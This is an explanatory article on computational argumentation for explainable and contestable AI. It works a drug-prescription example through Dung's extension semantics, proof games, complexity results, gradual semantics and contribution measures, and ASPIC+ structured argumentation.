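# Computational argumentation for explainable AI: how people and machines can check each other's reasoning

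## What is computational argumentation, and what could it explain?

Computational argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that represents arguments for and against claims and computes which of them can be accepted given the objections. Researchers developed it to model how people reason when their information is incomplete or contradictory, as it usually is in medicine, law and daily life. Many now apply it to explainable AI, which aims to make AI systems' decisions understandable to the people who use the systems or are affected by the decisions. They hope that a machine that presents its reasons as arguments will give people something specific to check, and that the machine can check people's reasons in the same way. The practical test is whether formal arguments help anyone find errors.

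### Arguments, attacks and supports

An argument is a claim and the reasons offered for it. Baroni, Toni and Verheij (2020), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, describe it as an answer to the question "Why X?". Under this definition, the answer doesn't have to be good. An argument attacks another if it counts against it and supports it if it counts in its favour.

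Suppose a hospital system advises on prescriptions. Argument a is that the patient should get drug X, because the symptoms match condition Y and X treats Y. Argument b is that the patient should not get X, because their record lists a contraindication, a condition that would make the drug dangerous for them. Argument c is that this entry should be disregarded, because it belongs to another patient. So c attacks b, and b attacks a. The first two arguments follow an example in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026), in which a physician adds a contraindication to a machine's case for a drug.

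If a is the only argument, the sensible conclusion is to prescribe. Adding b changes that conclusion to holding back. Adding c defeats b, and since no argument counters c, the case for prescribing is again as good as it was at the start.

Argument c is not itself a reason to give the drug. It helps a only by removing a's attacker, which researchers call defence. A support would be a direct reason to give the drug, such as that X worked for this patient last year. People seem to make this distinction too. *A Little of That Human Touch* (Rago, 2024) cites user studies by Polberg and Hunter in which support matched human reasoning and was distinct from defence.

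Argument a can stand even if X is not the right drug. Baroni and colleagues distinguish what people accept from what they believe. For example, a person can accept a supreme court's decision without believing it correct. An argumentation program computes what to accept given the arguments it has. If nobody enters c, the program will follow its rules correctly, but its advice against the drug will be wrong for the patient.

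### Why deduction cannot take a conclusion back

In defeasible reasoning, new information may overturn a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines reasoning as defeasible when its argument is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, meaning that the premises can all be true and the conclusion false. Medical diagnosis is a standard example.

Deductive logic does not allow this, because it is monotonic. If a set of premises Γ entails a conclusion φ, then Γ combined with any extra premises Δ still entails φ (if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ φ). New information can add conclusions but never remove them. The drug example breaks this pattern twice, because added information changes the conclusion from "prescribe" to "hold back" and then back to "prescribe".

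Suppose someone writes the case as a deduction anyway. Every patient with condition Y should get X, and this patient has Y, so this patient should get X. Now add that no patient with the contraindication should get X, and that this patient has it. It follows that the patient should not get X, but it still follows that the patient should. The premises are now inconsistent, and in classical logic they therefore entail every sentence, so the deduction can't be used to decide whether to give X. The writer can restore consistency only by declaring one of the premises false.

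If we write the exception into the rule, so that it covers every patient with Y and no contraindication, we can't conclude anything from it until somebody has proved that there is no contraindication. We would also have to rule out allergies, interactions with other drugs, and every other exception on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same objection about scientific laws that admit exceptions, because a complete list would be too cumbersome to state and nobody has met many of the exceptions yet. Argument c adds to the difficulty because it is an exception to an exception.

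The philosopher John Pollock gives an example with the same structure in *Defeasible Reasoning*. A person sees many swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then tells this person that not all swans are white. But Simon, whom the person considers very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark contains no information about swans, yet it restores the original conclusion, just as c restores a. The person never has reason to doubt the original sightings. For Pollock, reasoning is defeasible when one can withdraw the conclusion and keep every premise, which a valid deduction never allows.

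### Explanations built in, and explanations made afterwards

Most early AI systems ran on logic, so a user could fairly easily trace how they reached a decision, as Vassiliades, Bassiliades and Patkos note in *Argumentation and explainable artificial intelligence* (2021). Systems that learn from data can do things that are hard to achieve with logical rules, but their decisions are harder to trace.

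One response is to build the decision procedure out of arguments, so that the explanation is a record of what the procedure did. Čyras, Rago and colleagues call such explanations intrinsic in *Argumentative XAI* (2021). Their example is a film recommender by Briguez and colleagues that did not recommend *Hulk* to a user named Ana. The system had one argument for recommending the film and one against, and the second defeated the first. Ana can see how the system decided by looking at the two arguments.

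The other response starts from a finished model of another kind and constructs a "post-hoc" explanation. The quality of that explanation depends a good deal on how exactly the model is translated into arguments. In one case that Čyras and colleagues describe, the model assigns jobs to machines. Each possible assignment becomes an argument, and the scheduling constraints become attacks. The correspondence is complete, so an attack among the chosen arguments points to a real defect in the schedule, such as two jobs that ought to swap machines. Translations of neural networks have so far mostly been approximate, with the argument graph capturing only part of what the network does. Some systems fall between the survey's categories.

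Explanations made after a decision may lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects the process that produced the decision. Suppose the hospital system learned from old records that patients on a certain ward usually received X, and recommends X for that reason, while a separate program prints argument a as the explanation. Argument a is medically plausible and a doctor may well find it convincing, but it is unfaithful because the recommendation never depended on it. Even if the doctor refuted argument a completely, the recommendation would not change.

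This worry now applies to language models. They often write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps that leads up to the answer, which readers may take as the explanation. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that such chains fail to mention factors that affect the output.

Building a system on arguments solves only part of the problem. In the design that Vasileiou and colleagues propose, a language model writes candidate arguments, and a separate program, which always gives the same result for the same arguments, determines which to accept. The explanation is faithful to how the program made that choice, but it is still just as hard to see why the language model wrote those arguments and left out others.

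### Why researchers thought argument would suit explanation

Much of the motivation comes from research on how people explain things to one another. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on the subject and complained that explainable AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

According to Miller, people ask contrastive questions. They want to know why the system chose drug X rather than the drug they expected, so an answer that ignores the expected drug doesn't answer their question. They also want only one or two causes out of a very large number, and irrelevant details do harm. Miller describes an experiment by Tetlock and Boettger in which participants predicted the grades of a student called David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When the experimenters added irrelevant facts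 about David, participants predicted higher grades for him if he studied 3 hours and lower grades if he studied 31.

Explanation is also conversational, in that people fit what they say to the listener. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who had assaulted someone after a school fight, and asked them to explain the assault to a partner. Participants picked causes they thought the partner did not know about, so their explanations differed depending on the partner's knowledge.

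Arguments are appealing here because a graph can hold the case for X alongside the case for the alternative, a program can select only the arguments relevant to the question, and the listener can reply with arguments of their own. Antaki and Leudar, whose work Miller also reviews, found that most of the statements people make while explaining serve to support a claim. In their example, "The water is hot because the central heating is on" is an explanation if the listener already knows that the water is hot and an argument if the listener doubts it. A doctor reading a machine's advice is often like the doubting listener, because the doctor has not yet accepted that X is the right drug.

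The experiments studied people explaining things to other people, so they make the approach reasonable but don't test it. The theory is also disputed. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben's view that traditional theories of explanation can deal with contrast, which would make the move to contrastive theories interesting but unnecessary. Argument graphs also aren't automatically selective. A graph with several hundred nodes would overwhelm the doctor as much as the raw file would. Rago, who works on these methods, concedes that argumentation frameworks (graphs whose nodes are arguments and whose arrows are attacks) are not on their own sufficient explanations for people, so someone still has to decide what to show and in what format.

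### What a two-way check would require

A decision is contestable if a person can challenge it and a good challenge changes it. In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) argue that contestability requires an explanation from the system, grounds from the challenger, a way for the two to interact, and a way for the system to correct any faults the challenge exposes.

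Most explanation methods offer less. A counterfactual explanation, for example, names a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "without the contraindication on file, the system would have recommended X." That may be true, and it may prompt an alert doctor to recheck the file. But Leofante and colleagues object that such work disregards the possibility that the decision is wrong, perhaps because the data are wrong, and that the methods give one answer and allow no follow-up. A doctor who discovers the mix-up has no way to add argument c.

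If the system accepts arguments, a doctor can correct it. Suppose it has a and b and advises against the drug. A doctor who remembers the mix-up enters c, and the advice changes. The system can also correct the doctor. If it recommends X and the doctor objects with b, it can compare patient numbers across records and respond with c. A system that always deferred to the doctor would withhold a useful treatment in this case.

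For both versions to work, the machine has to show the reasons it actually uses, or the doctor will be attacking reasons that it didn't use. The doctor has to give reasons as well, because the machine can't examine an override that comes without any. And c must be open to attack, whoever puts it forward, since the comparison of patient numbers could also be faulty. Rules of dialogue settle how the two parties should take turns and what each may demand of the other.

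Leofante and colleagues reviewed the literature on contestable AI and found that it does not typically consider a system contesting a human, for instance over a flawed assumption about the subject. Designers might hesitate to build such a system because a machine that can argue a doctor out of a mistake can presumably also argue a doctor out of a correct objection. Vasileiou and colleagues, who want machines that reason with people rather than for them, leave the physician in control of how to weigh the evidence.

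### From Toulmin to language models

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued that practical reasoning does not consist only of proofs like those of mathematics. Pollock developed a theory of defeasible reasons from 1967 onward. Around 1980 AI researchers, who by Pollock's account did not know the philosophical work, rediscovered the idea as nonmonotonic logic, because their programs had to assume that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Phan Minh Dung took the decisive step for the field in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). He ignored what arguments contain, recorded only which ones attack which, and showed that most of the major approaches to nonmonotonic reasoning were special cases of the resulting theory. By 2021 there was enough work on explanation to fill two surveys, one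 by Vassiliades and colleagues and one by Čyras and colleagues. The labour of writing arguments and rules by hand often held back practical use, but language models have changed that because they can draft arguments from ordinary text. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a public web system in which a language model produces arguments about a yes-or-no question, and users can see them and contest the mistaken ones.

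## How does a program decide which arguments stand?

A program needs a rule, called a semantics, to turn "c attacks b, and b attacks a" into advice about a drug. The rule computes from an argument graph which arguments to accept or how strong each one is. Researchers have proposed many of these rules, and the choice between them can change the advice. In the drug example, which has three arguments, the most cautious of the classical rules accepts the case for prescribing, while two popular numerical rules score it below one half, which some systems treat as a rejection.

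### Defence as a calculation

Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* defines an argumentation framework as a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is a set of ordered pairs of those arguments. For the drug example, AR is {a, b, c} and attacks is {(b, a), (c, b)}.

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member or itself. In the drug example, {a, c} is conflict-free, but {a, b} is not, because b attacks a. A set S defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of S attacks the attacker. The set {c} defends a because c attacks b, the only attacker of a. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all of its members. The example has three admissible sets: the empty set, {c} and {a, c}. The set {a} is not admissible because it does not defend a against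 b, and {b} is not admissible because it does not defend b against c.

Dung's characteristic function F takes a set S and returns every argument that S defends. A program can start with the empty set and apply F until nothing changes:

- F(∅) = {c}
- F({c}) = {a, c}
- F({a, c}) = {a, c}

The empty set can't counter any attack, so it defends only arguments that have no attackers, and c is the only one. Once c is accepted, it defends a, so the program accepts a too. The third step adds nothing, so the program stops. It rejects b because an accepted argument attacks it.

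Dung uses these notions to define four semantics. Each picks out certain sets of arguments, called extensions, that a reasoner could accept together.

- A complete extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. There is always exactly one, and in a finite graph it is the set that the iteration above arrives at.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that cannot grow any larger and stay admissible.
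- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

In the drug example, all four give only {a, c}. They agree on every finite graph without cycles, so the choice between them matters only when arguments attack each other in a cycle.

### Where the four semantics disagree

The standard example is the Nixon diamond. Argument A is that Nixon is not a pacifist, because he is a Republican. Argument B is that Nixon is a pacifist, because he is a Quaker. Each attacks the other, so no argument is unattacked, and F(∅) and the grounded extension are both empty. But {A} and {B} each defend themselves, because each argument attacks its own attacker. Both sets are preferred and stable extensions. The complete extensions are {A}, {B} and the empty set.

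The same can happen in the hospital if a nurse adds argument d, that the contraindication does belong to this patient because the date of birth on the entry matches. Now c and d attack each other. Every argument in the graph has an attacker, so the grounded semantics accepts none of them and doesn't settle whether to prescribe the drug. The two preferred extensions are each a coherent account of the case. Under {a, c} the doctor should prescribe the drug, and under {b, d} the doctor should not.

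When there are several extensions, a program can accept an argument credulously, if at least one extension contains it, or sceptically, if every extension does. Under the preferred semantics, credulous acceptance would accept both a and b here, although b attacks a. This is useful for listing the options, but it is a dangerous basis for acting on them. An empty grounded extension accepts neither argument, which is safer, but somebody still has to decide whether to give the drug.

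The grounded extension can also seem too cautious. Suppose two clerks agree that the entry is not this patient's, but one says it belongs to Mrs Jones and the other says it belongs to Mr Smith. Their arguments attack each other, and each attacks b. Both preferred extensions contain a, because the contraindication belongs to another patient whichever clerk is right, but the grounded extension is still empty. Dung notes that, in general, the arguments common to all preferred extensions need not match the grounded extension. Accepting a seems reasonable if one of the clerks must be right, but less so if their disagreement suggests that neither checked.

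A different problem with the stable semantics is that a graph may have no stable extension. One argument that attacks itself is enough to cause this if no other argument attacks it, because no conflict-free set can then contain it or attack it. In a hospital system, one such argument about a different patient would leave the whole graph without a stable extension. Dung argued against the view, then common in logic programming, that a knowledge base without a stable extension must contain a bug.

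### Winning a discussion

The set {a, c} gives a doctor the result of the calculation but no reason for it, which a proof game can supply. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes a game for the grounded semantics between a proponent, who defends an argument, and an opponent, who challenges it. The proponent asserts that an argument "has to be the case", and the opponent answers that one of its attackers "can be the case". The opponent must concede an argument once all its attackers, if it has any, have been retracted, and must retract an argument used as a challenge after conceding one of that argument's attackers. The proponent wins if the opponent concedes the argument that opened the game.

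In the drug example, the proponent opens with a, the opponent challenges it with b, and the proponent replies with c. Nothing attacks c, so the opponent concedes c, retracts b, and then concedes a. In the Nixon diamond, the proponent opens with A and the opponent challenges it with B. The proponent can only reply with A again. The discussion ends when an argument is repeated, so the proponent loses.

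The ban on circular replies makes this a game for the grounded semantics. In an older version, only the opponent may repeat moves. *Credulous and Skeptical Argument Games for Complete Semantics* (2014) explains this rule by the high burden of proof that the grounded semantics places on whoever wants an argument accepted. A plan that wins whatever the opponent does forms a tree. Each challenge in that tree has exactly one reply below it, and the proponent makes the last move on every branch (*Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory*, 2019).

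The game is sound and complete, meaning that the proponent can always win with an argument exactly when it is in the grounded extension. This follows from the iteration of F. If a entered the set at some step, the set already contained a counterattacker for each attacker of a, and the proponent plays that counterattacker. Each reply comes from an earlier step than the argument it defends, so the proponent never has to go in a circle and eventually reaches an argument with no attackers.

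Because of this match, a transcript of the game is a faithful explanation of the computation. It is also easier to check than a list of accepted arguments, since a doctor who doubts argument a can raise the obvious objection, see the reply, and then attack the reply. Bowers and colleagues built their tool around this kind of exchange. Their largest example is *Popov v. Hayashi*, a legal dispute over who owned a baseball, with 77 arguments and 24 attacks. A user who clicks on a conclusion sees the argument for it and can open the challenges to that argument and the replies to those challenges. The tool keeps the tree small by leaving out counterarguments that make no difference under the grounded semantics. It produces the wording by applying fixed templates to the computed graph instead of using a language model, which could invent a better-sounding reason.

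When a conclusion is rejected, the tree shows which challenge is still unanswered. A doctor who sees that b has no reply knows that argument c would have to attack b.

### How hard is the computation?

Computing the grounded extension is easy. Each step adds at least one argument or ends the process, so a graph with n arguments needs at most n steps that add something, and each step only requires checking the attacks. The other semantics are harder because a program may have to search many candidate sets. *Design and Results of the Second International Competition on Computational Models* (2019), a report on a contest between argumentation programs, gives the following classification.

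| Semantics | Does at least one extension contain the argument? | Does every extension contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | P-complete | P-complete |
| Complete | NP-complete | P-complete |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete |

P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. For problems in NP, a program can check evidence for a "yes" answer in polynomial time. For instance, given an admissible set that contains a, it can quickly confirm that the set is conflict-free and defends its members, even if the set was hard to find. For problems in coNP, a program can check evidence for a "no" answer in polynomial time. A problem that is "complete" for a class is at least as hard as any other in that class. The sceptical question is easy for complete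 extensions because the grounded extension is the smallest of them, so the arguments they all share are exactly the grounded ones.

The entry Π₂ᵖ is one level higher. *Making Use of Advances in Answer-Set Programming for Abstract Argumentation Systems* (2011) defines it as the class of problems whose complements a nondeterministic machine can decide in polynomial time with an oracle that answers NP questions immediately. Disproving that every preferred extension contains the argument *a* requires finding one that does not. Checking that a set is preferred is already coNP-complete, because it means ruling out every larger admissible set.

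Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for an NP-complete problem or proved that none exists. So the table ranks the problems by difficulty and does not give running times. This difficulty hardly matters for graphs small enough to show to a person. Bowers and colleagues' tool recomputes all its arguments, attacks and labels in milliseconds after each change to its built-in examples.

*Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) studies infinite graphs in which each argument has finitely many attackers and a program can work out which they are. A program that builds the grounded extension step by step reaches each argument in it after finitely many steps, so it can confirm that an argument is accepted. But no program can recognise every argument outside the extension, because deciding whether an argument is in it is as hard as telling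 whether an arbitrary program will halt.

### Arguments with numbers

Dung's semantics treat an argument as fully in force until something attacks it. But a doctor may think that c is a fairly good guess, and that a past success with X counts a little in its favour. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) can represent both judgements. It consists of a set of arguments, a set of attacks, a set of supports that doesn't overlap with the attacks, and a function τ that gives every argument a base score between 0 and 1. A gradual semantics then computes each argument's final strength σ from its base score and the final strengths of its attackers and supporters. Potyka (2018), in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)*, mentions that base scores can come from the reputation of a source, its record of success, or the number of likes on social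 media.

Most gradual semantics work in two stages. First they combine the strengths of the attackers and supporters into one number, g, which is negative if the attackers prevail. Then they use g to move the base score towards 0 or 1. In DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate", the formulas are:

- g = (product of 1 − σ over all attackers) − (product of 1 − σ over all supporters), where a product over nothing equals 1
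- if g ≤ 0, the final strength is τ + τ·g
- if g > 0, the final strength is τ + (1 − τ)·g

The quadratic energy semantics adds strengths up instead of multiplying, and then squashes the result:

- g = (sum of σ over all supporters) − (sum of σ over all attackers), and E = g² / (1 + g²)
- if g ≤ 0, the final strength is τ − τ·E
- if g > 0, the final strength is τ + (1 − τ)·E

If a, b and c each have a base score of 0.5, c stays at 0.5 under both semantics because nothing attacks or supports it. In DF-QuAD, b has g = (1 − 0.5) − 1 = −0.5, so its strength falls to 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Then a has g = (1 − 0.25) − 1 = −0.25, so its strength falls to 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. In quadratic energy, b has g = −0.5 and E = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so its strength falls to 0.4. Then a has g = −0.4 and E of about 0.138, so its strength falls to about 0.43.

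| Semantics | c | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | accepted | rejected | accepted |
| DF-QuAD | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.43 |

### Why a threshold of 0.5 rejects the drug

Systems that need a yes-or-no answer often set a threshold at the middle of the strength scale. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026), for example, counts a claim as true if its final strength is at least 0.5. Under that rule, both gradual semantics advise against prescribing. The grounded semantics advises prescribing, given the same three arguments and two attacks.

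The reason is that defence works differently in the two approaches. Under the grounded semantics, c removes b from consideration, and a has the same status as if b had never been raised. In a gradual semantics, c only weakens b, so b still lowers a's strength. DF-QuAD would put a at 0.25 without c and puts it at 0.375 with c, so c reverses half of the loss that b causes. Reversing all of it would require b to drop to zero. In DF-QuAD this happens only if c has strength 1, which returns a to 0.5. In quadratic energy it never happens. Even if c has strength 1, b stays at 0.25 and a at about 0.47, and adding more attackers of b brings a closer to 0.5 without reaching it.

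If every base score is 0.5 and the graph contains only attacks, a threshold of 0.5 accepts exactly the arguments that have no attackers. These arguments form F(∅), the first step of Dung's iteration. The system computes how well each argument is defended, but the threshold discards this information.

A direct support can raise argument a above the threshold when defence can't. Adding the argument that X worked for this patient last year, with a base score of 0.5, raises a to 0.625 in DF-QuAD and to about 0.505 in quadratic energy.

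The base scores matter as much as the formulas. If all three base scores are 1, DF-QuAD gives c = 1, b = 0 and a = 1, which agrees with the grounded semantics. Quadratic energy gives c = 1, b = 0.5 and a = 0.8. A threshold of "at least 0.5" then accepts both b and a, even though b attacks a. Dung's semantics prevent this by requiring extensions to be conflict-free, but thresholds on strengths do not guarantee that the accepted arguments are conflict-free.

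The designer should therefore first decide what an unanswered objection means in the application. If c records that someone compared the patient numbers and found a mix-up, then b should be rejected, and both the grounded semantics and DF-QuAD with a base score of 1 for c represent this correctly. If c is a hunch, a strength of 0.375 for a is a sensible warning that a contraindication may still apply, and it would be reckless to accept a outright, as the grounded semantics does.

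A second lesson is to be careful about what 0.5 stands for. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, start every proposal at 0.5 and read a higher final strength as net support in the debate and a lower one as net opposition. Under this reading, 0.375 fairly describes a, since the only argument aimed directly at a is against it, but it doesn't mean that the doctor should withhold the drug. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, use strengths to rank the options instead of applying a threshold. In their medical example, where all base scores are again 0.5, antivirals and antibiotics both have a final strength of 0.40 and a bronchodilator has 0.31. A cut at 0.5 would reject all three treatments, but the doctor can still use the ranking to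 see which ones to consider first.

### What to ask of a gradual semantics

Researchers compare the many possible formulas by their general properties. Cavatorta and Rago (2026), in *Argumentation for Common Ground*, rely on two in particular to model how Israeli and Palestinian citizens reason about peace agreements. Under balance, an argument keeps its base score if its attackers and supporters are equally strong, doesn't end above that score if the attackers are stronger, and doesn't end below it if the supporters are stronger. Under monotonicity, raising an argument's base score, weakening its attackers or strengthening its supporters never lowers its final strength.

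DF-QuAD and quadratic energy have both properties, but only quadratic energy satisfies strict monotonicity, which requires such a change to make a difference. DF-QuAD violates it when an argument has an attacker of strength 1, because the product over its attackers is then zero and further attackers change nothing. A doctor could add a second sound objection and see the same number on the screen.

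Semantics can satisfy formal properties and still give quite different strengths. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) score a small graph about whether AI's effect on jobs is uncertain in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*. The claim starts at 0.5, with an attacker at 0.9 and supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. They report a final strength of 0.19 for DF-QuAD, 0.37 for quadratic energy, 0.41 for a semantics based on Euler's number and 0.62 for one modelled on neural networks. The 0.62 appears to be a slip, because the formula they print for that semantics gives 0.35, and a rise above 0.5 would break a principle that they list it as satisfying. With the correction, all four semantics lower the claim's strength, but the highest result is still more than twice the lowest.

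Alfano and colleagues also object to how the two main semantics combine attackers and supporters. In DF-QuAD, one attacker of strength 1 reduces an argument's strength to zero whatever its base score. If there is also a supporter of strength 1, the two cancel out, however many other attackers or supporters there are. Quadratic energy uses only the difference between the summed strengths of attackers and supporters, so two attackers of strength 1 against no supporters have the same effect as 102 against 100. Alfano and colleagues propose new semantics that take the totals into account.

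How bad this is depends on the case. A confirmed, deadly allergy should reduce the argument for a drug to zero. DF-QuAD does this, but quadratic energy is too mild because it reduces the argument only to half its base score. Both methods are harder to defend for a public debate with a hundred opinions on each side.

### Cycles

If a graph has no cycles, a program can order the arguments so that each comes after its attackers and supporters, then compute each strength once. Potyka shows that this takes time proportional to the size of the graph. If the graph has a cycle, no such order exists, so the usual method is to start from the base scores and update all the strengths repeatedly until they settle.

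Sometimes the strengths never settle. Under DF-QuAD, if the two arguments about Nixon both start with a base score of 1, each has an attacker of strength 1, so both drop to 0. With their attackers at 0, both return to 1, and the cycle repeats forever. With base scores of 0.5, the same pair settles at one third each. *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (Mossakowski and Neuhaus, 2018) proves that no semantics that adds up strengths, as quadratic energy does, can converge on every graph. The grounded extension, by contrast, always exists, though it is sometimes empty.

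One remedy is to damp the updates. Potyka's condition for guaranteed convergence is that any change in the strengths produces a smaller change in the next round. Dividing the effect of attackers and supporters by 2 meets this condition for the Nixon pair, and both arguments then settle at a strength of two thirds. But with this damping, no number of attackers can lower an argument's strength from 1 to below 0.5. Potyka calls the lost quality open-mindedness, and shows that the stronger the convergence guarantee from damping, the less a semantics can move an argument's strength from its base score.

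Another remedy avoids the trade-off by moving each strength continuously towards its newly computed value, at a speed equal to the remaining distance, instead of jumping there. The two Nixon arguments then fall gradually from 1 to 0.5 and stay there. The strengths converged in all the examples of divergence that Potyka examined, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that they converge for every graph.

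### Each argument's share in a final strength

A doctor who sees 0.375 next to the case for a drug will want to know which arguments produced that score. Counting the attacks on the path from an argument to a gives a rough answer. If the number is even, the argument works in a's favour, and if it is odd, the argument works against a, so c is for the drug and b is against it. Attribution methods also measure how much each argument contributes. Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024) compare four of these methods in *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*. Under DF-QuAD, the four methods give the following results for the drug example.

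| Method | What it measures | Share of b | Share of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | the strength of a now, minus its strength without the argument | −0.125 | +0.125 |
| Intrinsic removal | the same, after first deleting all attacks on and supports for the argument | −0.25 | +0.125 |
| Shapley value | the average change in a when the argument joins, over all orders of joining | −0.1875 | +0.0625 |
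| Gradient | the change in a per unit of change in the argument's base score, for tiny changes | −0.25 | +0.25 |

The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, averages each argument's effect over the orders in which the arguments can join. Here there are two orders. If b joins first, it lowers a from 0.5 to 0.25, and c then raises it to 0.375. If c joins first, it has no effect, because there is nothing for it to attack, and b then lowers a from 0.5 to 0.375. Averaging gives b −0.1875 and c +0.0625. These add up to −0.125, which is how far a has moved from its base score, whereas the removal shares add up to zero.

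Kampik and colleagues show that none of the four methods has every desirable property. Only the Shapley value guarantees that the shares add up to the total change. Only removal guarantees that deleting an argument with a negative share would help. Only the gradient guarantees the right direction for a small adjustment to a base score.

In some graphs these demands contradict each other. In one example, a topic argument with a base score of 0.5 has one supporter and two attackers, all with base scores of 0. Another argument, e, has a base score of 0.5 and supports all three. The topic's final strength is about 0.37. Without e it would be 0.5, so e weakens the topic. Yet making e slightly stronger raises the topic's strength, because as all three arguments approach full strength, the second attacker adds less and the supporter catches up with the attackers' combined effect. Whether e counts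 for or against the topic therefore depends on whether the user is considering deleting e or adjusting it.

Redundant evidence is a more common problem. If two laboratory tests each support a diagnosis with strength 1, and the diagnosis has a base score of 0.5, DF-QuAD gives the diagnosis a final strength of 1. The strength stays at 1 if either test is removed, so measuring contribution by removal gives each test zero, and a doctor might conclude that the tests were irrelevant. The Shapley value gives each test 0.25. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (2025) extends these methods to groups of arguments, so that a system can report what the two tests contribute together.

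All of these methods explain one argument's strength at a time, so they don't answer the contrastive questions that Miller described. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) answers them by subtracting an argument's share in one option from its share in the other. In its toy example, an animal has stripes and eats plants. Both features support "zebra", which scores 0.875. Eating plants also supports "horse", but stripes count against it, so it stays at 0.5. Measured by removal, eating plants adds 0.125 to the zebra's score, so it helps answer "why zebra?". But it adds 0.25 to the horse's score, so for "why zebra rather than horse?" it counts −0.125, while stripes count +0.375.

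## How are arguments built from facts and from rules with exceptions?

A doctor can learn from attribution scores how much argument b weakens argument a, but not what the objection is, because the graph only records that b attacks a. If the objection is that the patient doesn't have the symptoms, the doctor should examine the patient again. If it is that the symptoms point to a different condition, the doctor should look for another diagnosis, and if it is that X is the wrong drug for this patient, for another drug. As *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* points out, Dung's theory gives no guidance on what an argument contains or where attacks come from. Structured argumentation builds arguments from premises and rules, so a program can work out the attacks and show what each one targets.

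### The drug example in ASPIC+

ASPIC+ grew out of a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2007. It is a framework for specifying systems, so the designer chooses the facts, rules and preferences. Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, gives the definitions used here.

The designer supplies a knowledge base and a set of rules. The knowledge base contains axioms, which are certain and cannot be attacked, and ordinary premises, which are open to attack. A strict rule, written p → q, guarantees its conclusion if its conditions are true, while a defeasible rule, written p ⇒ q, only creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion. Defeasible rules can have names, so that it is possible to argue that a particular rule does not apply.

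The drug example needs three ordinary premises:

- *symptoms*: the patient has the symptoms of condition Y
- *own*: the contraindication entry in the file is about this patient
- *mismatch*: the patient number on the entry differs from this patient's number

It also needs five rules:

- d1: symptoms ⇒ Y
- d2: Y ⇒ give X
- d3: own ⇒ ¬d2 (if the contraindication is this patient's, rule d2 doesn't apply)
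- s1: mismatch → ¬own
- s2: own → ¬mismatch

The program builds arguments recursively. Each premise is an argument for itself. When the program has arguments for all the conditions of a rule, it can apply the rule to get a longer argument, which contains the earlier ones as subarguments.

- A1: symptoms. A2: A1 ⇒ Y. A3: A2 ⇒ give X.
- B1: own. B2: B1 ⇒ ¬d2. B3: B1 → ¬mismatch.
- C1: mismatch. C2: C1 → ¬own.

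A3, B2 and C2 are the old arguments a, b and c, but now their steps are visible. ASPIC+ has three kinds of attack:

- An argument undermines another if it contradicts one of its ordinary premises. C2 undermines B2 on the premise *own*.
- An argument rebuts another if it contradicts the conclusion of one of its defeasible steps. A negative laboratory test for Y would rebut A2, and A3 along with it.
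- An argument undercuts another if it denies that one of its defeasible rules applies. B2 undercuts A3 on rule d2.

No argument can attack a strict step. Anyone who rejects its conclusion has to find fault with something earlier in the argument, so B3 has to defend the entry by attacking *mismatch* itself.

Since B2 is an undercutter, it does not attack the diagnosis, and the doctor can see that the patient still has Y and needs another treatment. But an undercutter removes only one reason for giving X. If the system also had the rule "X worked for this patient last year ⇒ give X", B2 would not affect it, and the program could recommend X despite the contraindication. To block X whatever the reason, the designer would have to add a rule such as own ⇒ ¬(give X), which rebuts every argument for giving X. However, a rebuttal can fail, depending on the preferences between arguments.

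### Which attacks succeed

An undercutting attack always succeeds. A rebutting or undermining attack succeeds unless the attacking argument is weaker than the subargument it targets. ASPIC+ calls a successful attack a defeat, and the program applies Dung's semantics to the graph of defeats.

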